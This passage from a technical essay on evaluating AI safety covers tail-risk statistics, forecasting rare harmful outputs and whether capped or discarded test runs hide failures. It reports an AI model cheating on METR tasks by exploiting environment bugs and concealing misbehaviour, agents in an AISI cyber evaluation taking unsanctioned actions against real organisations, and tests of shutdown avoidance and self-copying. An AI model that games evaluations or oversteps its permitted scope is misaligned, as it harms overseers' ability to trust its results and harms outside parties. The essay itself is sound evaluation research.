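Worst-group scores reveal the problem only if the evaluator has defined the right groups in advance. Each group also needs enough runs of its own, and noise makes the worst group look worse than it is. If ten groups each have 100 runs and a true pass rate of 60%, the lowest observed rate will average about 52%.

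### Choosing a configuration by its tail

Agrawal, Koolen and Juneja (2020), in *Optimal Best-Arm Identification Methods for Tail-Risk Measures*, give a fixed-confidence procedure for finding the configuration with the lowest CVaR, the lowest quantile, or the lowest weighted sum of CVaR and mean. They use an equivalent formula for CVaR. In the notation used here, for a harm score X, it is the smallest value over all thresholds c of

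c + E[max(X − c, 0)] / α.

For the worst 1% of runs, the best threshold for D is 0, which gives 0.5/0.01 = 50. The best threshold for C is 10, and since no run of C exceeds 10, the result is 10.

After each run, the procedure treats the results so far as the true distributions and calculates how to divide further runs to settle the comparison fastest. It follows that division but ensures that every configuration gets some runs. It stops when the data are strong evidence against any configuration other than the current best having the lowest CVaR. As the permitted failure probability ζ approaches zero, the expected number of runs approaches the minimum for any procedure with the same guarantee.

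As with mean running times, a rare but enormous outcome could dominate the CVaR without appearing in any practical sample. Agrawal and colleagues therefore require that the score, when raised to some power above 1, have an average below a known limit. A harm scale with a fixed maximum meets this condition. Estimating a quantile doesn't require it, because making an outcome in the tail more extreme doesn't change the quantile.

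For pass/fail scores, choosing by CVaR, the average loss over the worst fraction α of outcomes, is the same as choosing by failure rate. If a failure counts as 1 and occurs with probability p, CVaR is p/α, capped at 1, so a lower failure rate never gives a higher CVaR. Agrawal and colleagues prove this equivalence for a broader class of one-parameter distributions. Tail measures are therefore useful mainly to evaluators who grade how severe each failure is.

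Tail measures such as CVaR also take more runs to estimate, because most runs give little information about the tail. In 1,000 runs, the worst 1% is only ten runs. The number of deletions by D would typically vary by about 2.2 between sets of that size, so the estimate of D's CVaR would vary by about 22 points around the true value of 50. In the worst case, the number of runs needed for a given precision grows roughly in proportion to 1/α, so measuring the worst 1% would take on the order of 100 times as many runs as measuring the mean.

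In one experiment with three simulated configurations, Agrawal and colleagues' procedure needed close to the theoretical minimum number of runs. But that experiment measured the worst 40% of outcomes, which is much easier than measuring the worst 1%.

### Testing where failures are likely

The weights that correct for uneven sampling also help measure rare failures, if the evaluator knows roughly which prompts are likely to cause them. This is called *importance sampling*. Suppose 0.1% of users' prompts are of a risky type, and the system fails 10% of the time on these and never on the rest. The overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000, so 1,000 random runs would probably show no failures.

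If half of the 1,000 runs use risky prompts instead, about 50 of them will fail. Risky prompts are now 500 times as common as in real use, so each failure gets a weight of 1/500. The estimated failure rate is 50 × (1/500) / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 14%. Random sampling would need more than 500,000 runs for the same precision.

The result can mislead if failures also occur somewhere unexpected. Suppose ordinary prompts also fail, once in 10,000 runs, which doubles the true rate. The 500 ordinary runs then have a 95% chance of showing no failure, in which case the estimate is half the true rate and its small standard error makes it look reliable. If an ordinary prompt does fail, its weight is about 2, and the estimate jumps to roughly ten times the true rate. The estimate would be right on average over many evaluations, but an evaluator runs only one. Reporting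 the ordinary runs separately as well is safer. By the 3/n rule, 500 runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.6% on ordinary prompts.

In 2018, Uesato and colleagues used this approach on agents that drove a simulated car or controlled a simulated humanoid. They trained a model to predict failures, using data from earlier, weaker versions of the same agents because those versions failed often enough to learn from. They used the predictions to choose which situations to test, then weighted the results to keep the estimated failure rate unbiased. They found failures and estimated their rates orders of magnitude faster than with random testing.

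In 2019, Webb and colleagues estimated how often random changes to an image would make a classifier get it wrong. Their method splits a very rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with random inputs, keeps those that come closest to causing an error, generates new inputs near them, and repeats. If a tenth of the inputs pass each of six stages, the event has a probability of about one in a million, which the evaluator can estimate without drawing a million samples. The method needs a score for how close each input came to causing a failure, but a chatbot's response usually shows only whether it failed.

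### Finding a failure is not estimating its rate

Many evaluators adjust prompts until one makes the model fail. A single such prompt proves that the failure is possible, which may be enough reason to fix it. But how many they find depends on how hard they search, and they can't convert that number into a failure rate unless they know how likely users are to send them.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways that searching for failures can mislead. A search may find a failure too rare to ever come up in practice, or it may miss common failures because it varied the wrong part of the input or got stuck before reaching the worst prompts. A search that finds nothing does not support a 3/n bound, because its runs were not random draws from real use.

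### Forecasting the worst prompt from a small sample

Jones and colleagues ask how bad the worst of, say, 100,000 prompts will be when the evaluator can test only 1,000. They measure each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one run on that prompt produces a specified behaviour. Two prompts that have never produced a harmful answer can have very different elicitation probabilities, such as one in a thousand and one in a billion. The evaluator can use these differences to estimate how quickly the risk rises towards the worst prompts, even without having seen a failure.

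The forecast has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of prompts and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Fit a straight line through these ten points.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1 in n to forecast the highest score among n prompts, then convert the score back to a probability.

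The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the far tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, which makes this plot approximately straight.

On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies ln p by the same factor. In the next table, the exponent shrinks by a third at each step, so 10⁻⁶ becomes 10⁻⁴. For simplicity, the line goes through two measured values instead of ten.

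| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Small changes in the measurements can change the forecast considerably. If the first value were 1 in 316,000, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be about 1 in 130 instead of 1 in 60. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the forecast is sensitive to the sample because it uses only ten scores.

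They forecast three quantities: the highest elicitation probability among n prompts, the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, and the chance of at least one failure when every prompt runs once. This last chance can be high even when no single prompt is likely to fail. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

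### How accurate the forecasts were

The main tests concerned misuse. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts asking how to make the substance. Jones and colleagues then calculated how likely four models were to give a specific harmful answer. Language models assign a probability to every possible next token, so one pass through the model is enough to calculate this. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

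They compared the straight-line fit with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the prompts in the sample. Ordinary prompts largely determine that curve, so it can be badly wrong about the few highest-scoring prompts. The table also includes tests of misaligned choices, described below. Errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

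| Forecast | Straight-line fit | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of prompts above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: highest elicitation probability | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: share of prompts above 50% | 1.05 | 4.10 |

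An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, which is large for a release decision. The error seems to come from a minority of very poor forecasts. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Forecasts improved with larger samples, and 86% of misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten when 900 prompts were used to forecast results for 90,000.

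The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low makes a system look safer than it is. The straight-line fit was too low in 34% of cases and the log-normal baseline in 72%. An unbiased method would be too low about half the time, so the straight-line fit tends to overestimate risk rather than underestimate it. However, it provides no margin of error, so an evaluator can't tell which forecasts are too low.

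To study misaligned choices, the researchers wrote multiple-choice questions in which one option involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying the model elsewhere. They varied the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and measured the probability of the misaligned option. The forecasts of the highest probability were much closer here. Forecasts are most useful when no system prompt in the sample has pushed that probability above 50%. In those cases, the error rose from 0.06 to 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the baseline. Answers to synthetic multiple-choice questions may also differ from what a model does in an open-ended task.

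The probability of one specific sentence is also a limited measure of misuse, because a model can word the same information in many ways. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on complete responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used 10,000 prompts with at least 100 responses each, and checked for a keyword to judge whether a response contained useful information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

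That test took at least a million responses. With 100 responses per prompt, the lowest observable failure rate above zero is 1%, and a prompt with no observed failures has no usable score. When fewer than ten prompts for a substance had failure rates above zero, the researchers increased the number of responses per prompt to 500. Since the fit needs only the ten highest scores, they suggest stopping early on prompts that are unlikely to be among them. They also suggest importance sampling, but they tested neither method.

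Researchers tested whether forecasts could help allocate a budget. An evaluator looking for the worst prompt could generate many test prompts with a cheap model or fewer with a better model that cost 10 to 100 times as much. Using small trials of both options, the forecast picked the better one in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better in most settings. When the two options actually differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time.

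All these forecasts assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues varied the number of prompts but not their type. A developer with records of past use may nearly meet this assumption, but attackers change their prompts in response to the model. The experiments also covered deployments only up to about a thousand times as large as the sample, so forecasts for billions of requests rely on the line staying straight well beyond the tested range.

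### Counting runs that stopped before a failure

An evaluator can also measure risk by how many attempts it takes to get the first unsafe response. A run that stops after 50 safe responses is then censored.

Suppose an evaluator tests 100 scenarios and ten fail on the first attempt. To save money, the evaluator stops testing 50 of the others, and four of the remaining 40 fail on the second attempt. Counting the stopped scenarios as safe gives a failure rate of 14% after two attempts, which is too low. Leaving them out gives 14 out of 50, or 28%, which is too high. The *Kaplan–Meier estimator*, which medical researchers use when patients leave a trial early, calculates the survival rate at each attempt from the scenarios still being tested, then multiplies the rates. Here 90% survive the first attempt and 36 out of 40, or 90%, survive the second, so the failure rate is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%.

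*Helpful to a Fault* (2026), which measures how often AI agents assist with illicit tasks, uses this estimator for the number of strategies a tester tries before the agent first complies. If the agent has not complied by the maximum number of strategies, the scenario counts as censored. That maximum is the same for every scenario, so the estimate equals the share of scenarios in which the agent has complied so far. The estimator matters more when an adaptive evaluation stops runs at different points.

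It is valid only if the decision to stop a run does not depend on how close that run was to failing. If the evaluator had stopped the 50 scenarios because they looked safe, the 40 that continued would be riskier than average, and the 19% estimate would be too high.

### Lower bounds on the time to an unsafe response

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that predicts, for each new prompt, a lower bound on the number of responses it takes to get an unsafe one. The bound holds for 90% of prompts. If responses are independent and one in 1,000 is unsafe, the ideal bound for that prompt is about 105. The method can also apply when each response depends on earlier ones.

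They first train a model to predict this number from the text of the prompt. Its predictions may be wrong, so they correct them on a separate set of calibration prompts:

1. For each calibration prompt, use the model's prediction to set a cap on the number of responses.
2. Decide at random, with a known probability for each prompt, whether to run it up to the cap or not at all.
3. When an unsafe response comes before the predicted bound, count it with a weight of one divided by the probability that the prompt would run.
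4. Choose the highest setting of the bounds at which the weighted share of such misses stays within 10%.

Davidov and colleagues choose the probabilities in the second step to minimise the average weight within the budget, because large weights make the result unstable. Suppose half the prompts have a cap of 10 responses and half a cap of 1,000, and the budget allows an average of 100 per prompt. A simple rule that gives each prompt an expected 100 responses where possible runs all the low-cap prompts and 10% of the high-cap ones, leaving almost half the budget unused. The optimised rule uses the rest to run 19% of the high-cap prompts, so their weight falls from 10 to about 5.3.

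The evaluator must set the caps before seeing any responses from the calibration prompts, because extending a run when its responses look worrying would make the weights wrong. This requirement rules out the adaptive caps of Structured Procrastination and its successors.

The guarantee holds for any language model and any accuracy of the predictions, but it allows for a shortfall below 90%. With probability at least 1 − ζ, coverage is at least

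0.9 − √( (2γ² + 5)·ln(1/ζ) / N ),

where N is the number of calibration prompts and γ is an upper limit on the weights. With 20,000 prompts and ζ = 0.05, this gives 87% if every prompt runs (γ = 1), but only 72% if γ is 10.

In practice coverage was much closer to 90%. Davidov and colleagues had the small model Llama 3.2 1B complete about 99,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a data set for measuring toxic language, and used a classifier to decide which completions were toxic. Over five repetitions, their optimised method stayed near 90% coverage at every budget tested. The uncorrected predictions were too cautious, and a simpler method that chose caps without looking at the prompts gave invalid bounds when the budget was small. With larger budgets, the optimised method gave higher and therefore more useful bounds.

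The calibration budget, however, excludes the responses used to train the prediction model. Training took 500 responses for each of about 50,000 prompts, or roughly 25 million of the 30 million responses in the experiment. An evaluator who has to generate that data for every new model saves much less than the calibration budget alone would indicate.

### Allocating the budget during the test

*How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?* (Feldman and Romano, 2026) presents DAPRO, which applies dynamic budget allocation to multi-turn conversations. *How Efficient Is Your Agent* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) addresses the related problem of tasks that arrive one after another. Its method, PROBE, gives an upper bound on the number of steps an agent will need to complete each task and corrects later bounds as results come in.

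For each task, PROBE uses past results and the remaining budget to choose the probability of running the agent up to the bound. A miss means the agent needs more steps than the bound allows. If the probability of running is 25%, each observed miss counts as 4 to make up for the tasks that did not run. These large corrections make the bounds fluctuate, so PROBE, like FAQ, adds predictions that can reduce the variation without biasing the average. If the predicted miss rate is 10%, a task that does not run counts as 0.1, an observed success within the bound as −0.3 and an observed miss as 3.7.

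Lotan and colleagues tested PROBE on software engineering, document retrieval and instruction following, with a target coverage of 90%. Actual coverage was close to the target, and the bounds were tighter than those from a version that used the weights without predictions. The proven guarantee is much weaker. For 1,000 tasks that each have at least a 10% chance of running, a single term in the formula subtracts about 25 percentage points at 95% confidence.

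The same approach could measure the time until an agent does something unsafe, but these experiments measured only the time to success. An upper bound gives the time by which a failure will probably have happened, whereas Davidov and colleagues' lower bound gives how long the system will probably stay safe. Lotan and colleagues warn that their guarantee is not a complete certificate of safety.

Both guarantees hold on average over all prompts or tasks. The 10% of prompts for which a bound fails could all be of the same dangerous type, and Davidov and colleagues caution against assuming 90% coverage within a group selected for its high or low bounds. An evaluator could ask for 99.99% coverage instead, but checking it would take about 30,000 calibration prompts without a miss, even if the budget were large enough to run every prompt up to its bound.

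## Does discarding hard cases hide safety-relevant failures?

A bound that fails on 10% of prompts may fail on the ones that matter most. The same risk arises whenever an evaluator sets cases aside. "Discarding" can refer to four practices, which leave the evaluator with different amounts of information.

| Practice | What goes missing | What the evaluator still has |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping runs at a cap | The rest of each unfinished run | The transcript up to the cap |
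| Excluding finished runs | Runs that look invalid, for example because the model cheated | The full transcript and result |
| Removing test cases | All results on those cases, for every configuration | Results from before the removal |
| Testing on a reduced subset | All runs on the untested cases | Nothing, or a prediction based on other models |

The discarded share in (ε,δ)-optimality covers only capped runs, but the same arithmetic limits what any of these practices can hide.

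### How much a discarded share can hide

Suppose an evaluator drops a share δ of the cases. Let f be the rate of harmful outcomes among the remaining cases and g the rate among the dropped ones. The true rate is (1 − δ)f + δg. The evaluator doesn't know g, which could be anything from 0 to 1, so the true rate lies between

(1 − δ)f and (1 − δ)f + δ.

This range is δ wide whatever f is, and more runs on the remaining cases can't narrow it.

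In the thousand-task example, a 10-minute cap leaves 20 long tasks unfinished. If the other 980 finish without harm, f is 0 and the true rate is between 0 and 2%. Suppose five of the 20 long tasks would have ended in harm. The true rate is then 0.5%, but the evaluator records no harm and, applying the 3/n rule to the 980 clean runs, would wrongly conclude that the rate is below 0.3%. If long tasks are known to make up 2% of the total, the correct upper limit is 0.98 × 0.3% + 2%, or about 2.3%.

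Reading the capped transcripts can narrow the range slightly. If two of the 20 agents had already done harm by minute 10, the lower end rises to 0.2%. The upper end stays at 2%, because the other 18 might still have done harm later.

A range this wide is a minor problem for an average score. But an evaluator who needs to show that a harmful outcome occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs cannot do so with a δ of 2%, which is 200 times that rate.

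Testing a random 50 of 1,000 tasks leaves out 95% of them, but the untested tasks resemble the tested ones on average, so the usual bounds on sampling error apply. The wider range is needed when cases are removed for a reason specific to them, such as their running time, what the model did, or a reviewer's opinion of them.

How much harm an evaluator misses depends on how concentrated the harm is in the dropped cases. An evaluator who drops a share δ of the cases measures only the harm rate f among the rest. If the harm rate among the dropped cases is c times as high, the true rate is f × (1 − δ + δc). The measured rate is half the true rate when c = (1 + δ)/δ.

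| Discarded share δ | Concentration at which the observed rate is half the true rate |
|---|---|
| 2% | 51 times |
| 10% | 11 times |
| 30% | 4.3 times |
| 52% | 2.9 times |

The last row shows the share of tasks that GPT-6 Astra left unsolved in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0. Dropping 2% of cases hides half the harm only if harm is extremely concentrated in those cases. An evaluator who drops half the cases hides that much even if harm is only mildly concentrated in them.

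### Excluding the runs in which a model cheated

METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, found that its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on which finished runs it excluded. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task rules out. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

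| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Dropping the disputed runs makes the interval very wide. Its upper end, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work and about 880 times the lower end, compared with eight times under the standard method. This happens because dropping those runs left no data for several informative long tasks, which largely determine where the success rate falls to 50%.

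Dropping runs can also bias the estimate. Suppose a model attempts a task ten times, solves it honestly once, fails honestly once and cheats eight times. Its success rate is 10% if cheating counts as failure, 90% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator drops the eight runs. The 50% is a fair estimate of honest ability if the model cheats at random. If it cheats mostly when it is stuck, the evaluator is mostly dropping runs the model was likely to fail, and 50% is too high.

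The dropped runs are also evidence about the model's behaviour. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested on the same agent software, and it lists cheating and concealing misbehaviour among Sol's undesirable tendencies. An evaluator who deletes those runs to get a cleaner measure of ability loses that finding. Counting them as failures keeps them in the data but gives cheating the same score as an honest failure.

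METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. It relied on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other models. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### What a fixed budget leaves unsolved

Caps can also hide a model's abilities, which matters for safety when an ability is dangerous. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives a harmless example. Models had to prove or disprove 68 open conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, writing their proofs in a formal language that a program can check. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none. All the other attempts ran out of budget.

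Of Astra's 68 runs, 66 (97%) were therefore censored. The two solutions set a lower limit on what it can do, but the censored runs provide almost no evidence about what it could do with more money.

Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with larger budgets and different agent setups. Astra solved three more conjectures, each for more than the $300 cap ($363 to $1,384). The benchmark run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, so the spending beyond the benchmark run came to roughly $67,000 per additional solution. Another 172 attempts on the remaining conjectures all failed.

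Even with a higher cap, a single attempt at each of the three extra conjectures could easily have missed some solutions. Astra solved one of them in two of four attempts and each of the other two in one of three. Epoch AI therefore keeps the official score at 3% and reports the extra solutions separately.

As of September, Astra had left 66 of the 68 conjectures unsolved within $300, but it would have been a mistake to infer that they were out of reach for AI. As of 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by anyone, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI.

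In a test of dangerous abilities, the same score would estimate how often an attacker succeeds when spending $300 per target and trying once. It wouldn't be an upper limit for someone who can spend $1,400 and try four times.

### Ten runs out of 122

According to its *Incident Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a routine cyber evaluation 122 times across seven models in July 2026, with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. In ten of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action directed at real people or organisations. AISI found no evidence that this caused real-world harm.

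Those ten runs are 8.2% of the total, so a rule that drops 12 runs, just under 10%, could remove all of them. Dropping 12 at random would remove one on average. Whether a real rule would remove them depends on whether it selects for the same behaviour. A rule based on cost might, since an agent that keeps looking for another way in also keeps adding to the cost of its run. But AISI's summary doesn't give the length of each run, so we can't check.

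The benchmark score would not have revealed the problem either, because it records only whether the agent solved the challenge. Security monitoring flagged unusual network traffic, and staff then reviewed all the transcripts.

The 8.2% is also not an estimate of how often agents misbehave in general. One model accounted for 17 of the 19 actions AISI catalogued, and the runs were not independent because some agents reused material left by an earlier agent. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

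In some of the 122 runs, a prompt error made the agent believe it could not solve the task without going beyond the permitted scope. A careful evaluator would leave those runs out of the ability score because they are defective as a test of skill. But they are still useful evidence of what an agent does when it thinks the permitted methods cannot work.

### The case for removing bad test cases

Many cases look hard only because they are broken. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a benchmark of 500 software problems, each already screened by three experts. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). The tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need in 35.5% of the audited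 problems, and checked for features that the task description never mentioned in another 18.8%.

More than half of these problems were therefore hard at least partly because of their tests or instructions. If the 82 faulty problems were impossible to solve and all the others were sound, a perfect model would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

Some models passed faulty problems, however, because they had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled from the software's release notes the name of a parameter that the tests required but the task did not explicitly ask for. Keeping such problems favours models that have seen the solutions over those that haven't.

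OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports two separate reviews of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents under human supervision classified 200 tasks as broken, and software engineers classified 249 as broken. Models had reached a pass rate of 80.3% on the same tasks, or about 587 passes. The first review left 531 sound tasks and the second left 482, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the first count, or 105 by the second.

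Some of those passes may be false, because some tests were too weak to detect an incomplete fix. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the AI agents in 4.1%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some models also copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which is why the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro.

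An audit that only checks failures will miss such false passes. The SWE-bench Verified audit did not cover the 362 problems that o3 solved consistently, so any of their tests that accept bad solutions are still in the benchmark. Correcting only wrongly failed solutions can raise scores but never lower them. That is a particular problem in a safety evaluation, where a false pass may be a harmful outcome that the grader missed.

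Removing bad cases can also make real failures easier to see. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned up fifteen older benchmarks on which models scored so well that people tended to blame the remaining errors on bad labels. They gave each question to several models, inspected every one that at least one model got wrong, and corrected the answers to the flawed ones or removed them.

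| Benchmark | Average errors per model before cleaning | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple arithmetic problems) | 18.8 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 16.6 | 15.0 |

About half of the errors on GSM8K and nearly all of those on Winograd were real rather than due to the benchmark. After removing the errors due to the benchmark, Vendrow and colleagues could look for patterns in the real ones. Asked which of two events happened second, three models gave the first event in more than 85% of generated examples. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up the result of a division that was already a whole number, and did so 20% of the time when the correct answer was prime.

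These models date from January 2025 or earlier, so the error counts are out of date, but the argument for cleaning doesn't depend on those counts. If 5% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, an evaluator can easily dismiss a real failure rate of 2% as label errors. However, the method misses a wrong label if every model agrees with it.

A question with no right answer can't measure ability, so it doesn't count towards δ when the evaluator estimates ability. A faulty task can still be useful for measuring behaviour, as in the AISI case. An agent that breaks the rules because its task is impossible has still broken them, and users will sometimes give it impossible or ambiguous tasks.

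### What a reduced benchmark can miss

Evaluators can also test a new model on a small part of a benchmark and predict the rest from older models' results. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared eleven ways of doing this on 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. They limited every method to 50 questions per new model. In one experiment, they drew the older and newer models at random from the same pool. In the other, they used the worst half as the older models and the top 30% as the newer ones, which is closer to what happens when a developer releases a better model.

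| Method (50 questions) | Average error, similar models | Average error, stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 points | 4.6 points |
| Random sample with regression | 2.9 points | 13.6 points |
| Best of 10,000 samples with regression | 2.7 points | 12.8 points |
| Random sample with corrected predictions | 3.3 points | 4.0 points |

The regression learns how older models' scores on the 50 questions relate to their full scores. For models similar to these, it cuts the error by more than a third, almost regardless of which questions are sampled. But the relationship does not hold for stronger models, and adding questions barely helps. With 200 questions, the regression is still off by 11.1 points, compared with 2.0 for a plain average.

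The last method in the table corrects its predictions with the new model's actual answers, much as FAQ does. It was the only method that still beat the plain average for stronger models, but its advantage fell from about 13% with 50 questions to 2% with 200.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that a plain random sample beats every other method if it has twice as many questions, even among similar models. Their averages support this for stronger models, where 100 random questions give an error of 3.1 points and the best method gives 4.0 with 50, but not for similar models, where the errors are 3.3 and 2.7 points.

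Newer work refines the predictions. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) chooses questions for their relevance to the full score. The method in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) works even when the older models answered different questions. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) partly addresses unreliable predictions by using disagreement between predictors as a warning sign.

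Like FAQ, these methods are designed to recover a score, so little in their design favors keeping a question on which one model in fifty leaks a password.

In *MemRiskBench*, Jiang, Yuan and Li (2026) directly tested whether small subsets preserve information about risk. Their benchmark has 120 scripted episodes, 24 for each of five risks, in which an agent has to manage its memory over a long interaction. The risks include passing one user's data to another and forgetting a rule such as "do not send". They tested five small models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The smallest had an average score of 77.5% but passed only one of the 24 episodes on data leaks. (The abstract gives 4% as a leak rate, but in the results it is this model's pass rate on those episodes.) Some of its failures may be harmless, because the default scoring counts a refusal as a failure.

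They then reduced the benchmark to 24 episodes and checked whether the subset still identified the two models with the lowest pass rates, which they call high-risk. Random subsets identified 60% of the high-risk models on average. Subsets with equal numbers of episodes for each risk identified only 35%. Their own selection method identified both models, but so did simply choosing the episodes on which the models' results varied most.

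This is a limited test of safety, because a model with a low overall pass rate doesn't necessarily have the most severe failures. Fail coverage, apparently the share of recorded failures that a subset keeps, was 20% for random subsets and 32% for the best ones. If that reading is right, even the best subsets dropped about two thirds of the failures.

Episodes chosen using existing models can underrepresent a new model's main weakness. Jiang and colleagues also chose 24 episodes using only four of the models, then tested the fifth, the smallest, on them. Twenty of the episodes were about conflicting facts, which left one for each of the other four risks, including data leakage, the smallest model's worst weakness. That model scored 81.2% on the subset, compared with 77.5% on the full benchmark.

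Other methods deliberately remove the easiest and hardest tasks. Jiang and colleagues describe a filter by Ndzomga (2026) that keeps only tasks with past pass rates between 30% and 70%. It removes 44% to 70% of tasks, and the resulting ranking has a correlation of about 0.94 with the original. But a rare failure on an easy task would go unseen, because the filter drops tasks that almost every model solves.

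### Are the hard cases the harmful ones?

This matters only if harm is concentrated in the cases that evaluators drop. One reason to expect this for agents is that longer runs give them more time to do harm. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing something harmful in each minute, whatever the task. In a full pass through the thousand-task benchmark, we would expect about 1.3 harmful events, 1.2 of them in the 20 long tasks. With a 10-minute cap, the pass takes 91% less time, but the expected number of harmful events falls to 0.12, so the evaluation misses 91% of them.

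If the risk per minute is constant, a long task is almost 600 times as likely to involve harm as a short one, far above the 51 times at which discarding 2% of cases hides half the total harm. This is true even if difficulty doesn't affect the agent's behaviour. But the constant risk is only a guess. If an agent meets a hostile web page in its first minute and follows the instructions on it, most of the risk comes early and a cap hides much less.

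Difficulty may also change how an agent behaves. AISI sees good reason to think that near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions. But difficulty does not fully explain the behaviour, because some agents acted the same way when they had the instructions they needed. METR's results fit the same idea, since several long tasks had no runs left once it dropped the ones with cheating. This evidence is only suggestive, because a task with few runs can lose them all fairly easily, and METR gives no cheating rates by task length.

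In *MemRiskBench*, four of the five models passed fewer episodes as the difficulty rose from easy to medium to hard. Harder episodes were longer and had more distractions. This is the closest evidence here to a direct comparison of difficulty and risk, but a model can fail an episode because it refused, couldn't do the task, or did something harmful.

There is also evidence against the premise. The errors Vendrow and colleagues found were on grade-school problems that took a model a few seconds. Such errors are harmless in a benchmark but could matter in a medical or financial setting. Misuse doesn't require long runs either. The dangerous answers in the forecasting work by Jones and colleagues were single responses to single prompts, and a time cap would have excluded hardly any of them.

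Doing harm can also take skill, since an agent that is stuck on the first step of a task may use up its whole budget without being able to damage anything. In *MemRiskBench*, the weakest model obeyed all 24 explicit constraints, while the other four each broke two or three. These numbers are too small to prove a trend, because even the largest difference, 24 constraints obeyed against 21, would arise by chance about 23% of the time if the models were equally reliable. But the result does show that a model with a low pass rate need not break rules often.

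The answer therefore probably depends on the kind of failure. In tests of harmful requests, where each response is short, evaluators miss more failures by leaving out prompts or giving up on them too soon than by capping run times. For agents that act over many hours, the cap is a larger concern. When half or more of the tasks are unfinished, as for Astra on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, the evaluator would miss half of the harm if it were only about three times as common in the unfinished runs.

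The evidence here does not compare the harm rate in runs that would hit a cap with the rate in runs that finish early under the same configuration, which would settle the question. AISI and METR give total counts or overall estimates without that split. Measuring it would mean letting many long runs continue to the end. If 1% of ten-hour runs ended in harm, an evaluator would need about 500 of them, or 5,000 hours of machine time, to expect five harmful outcomes.

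## What should an evaluator do with the cases it cannot afford to finish?

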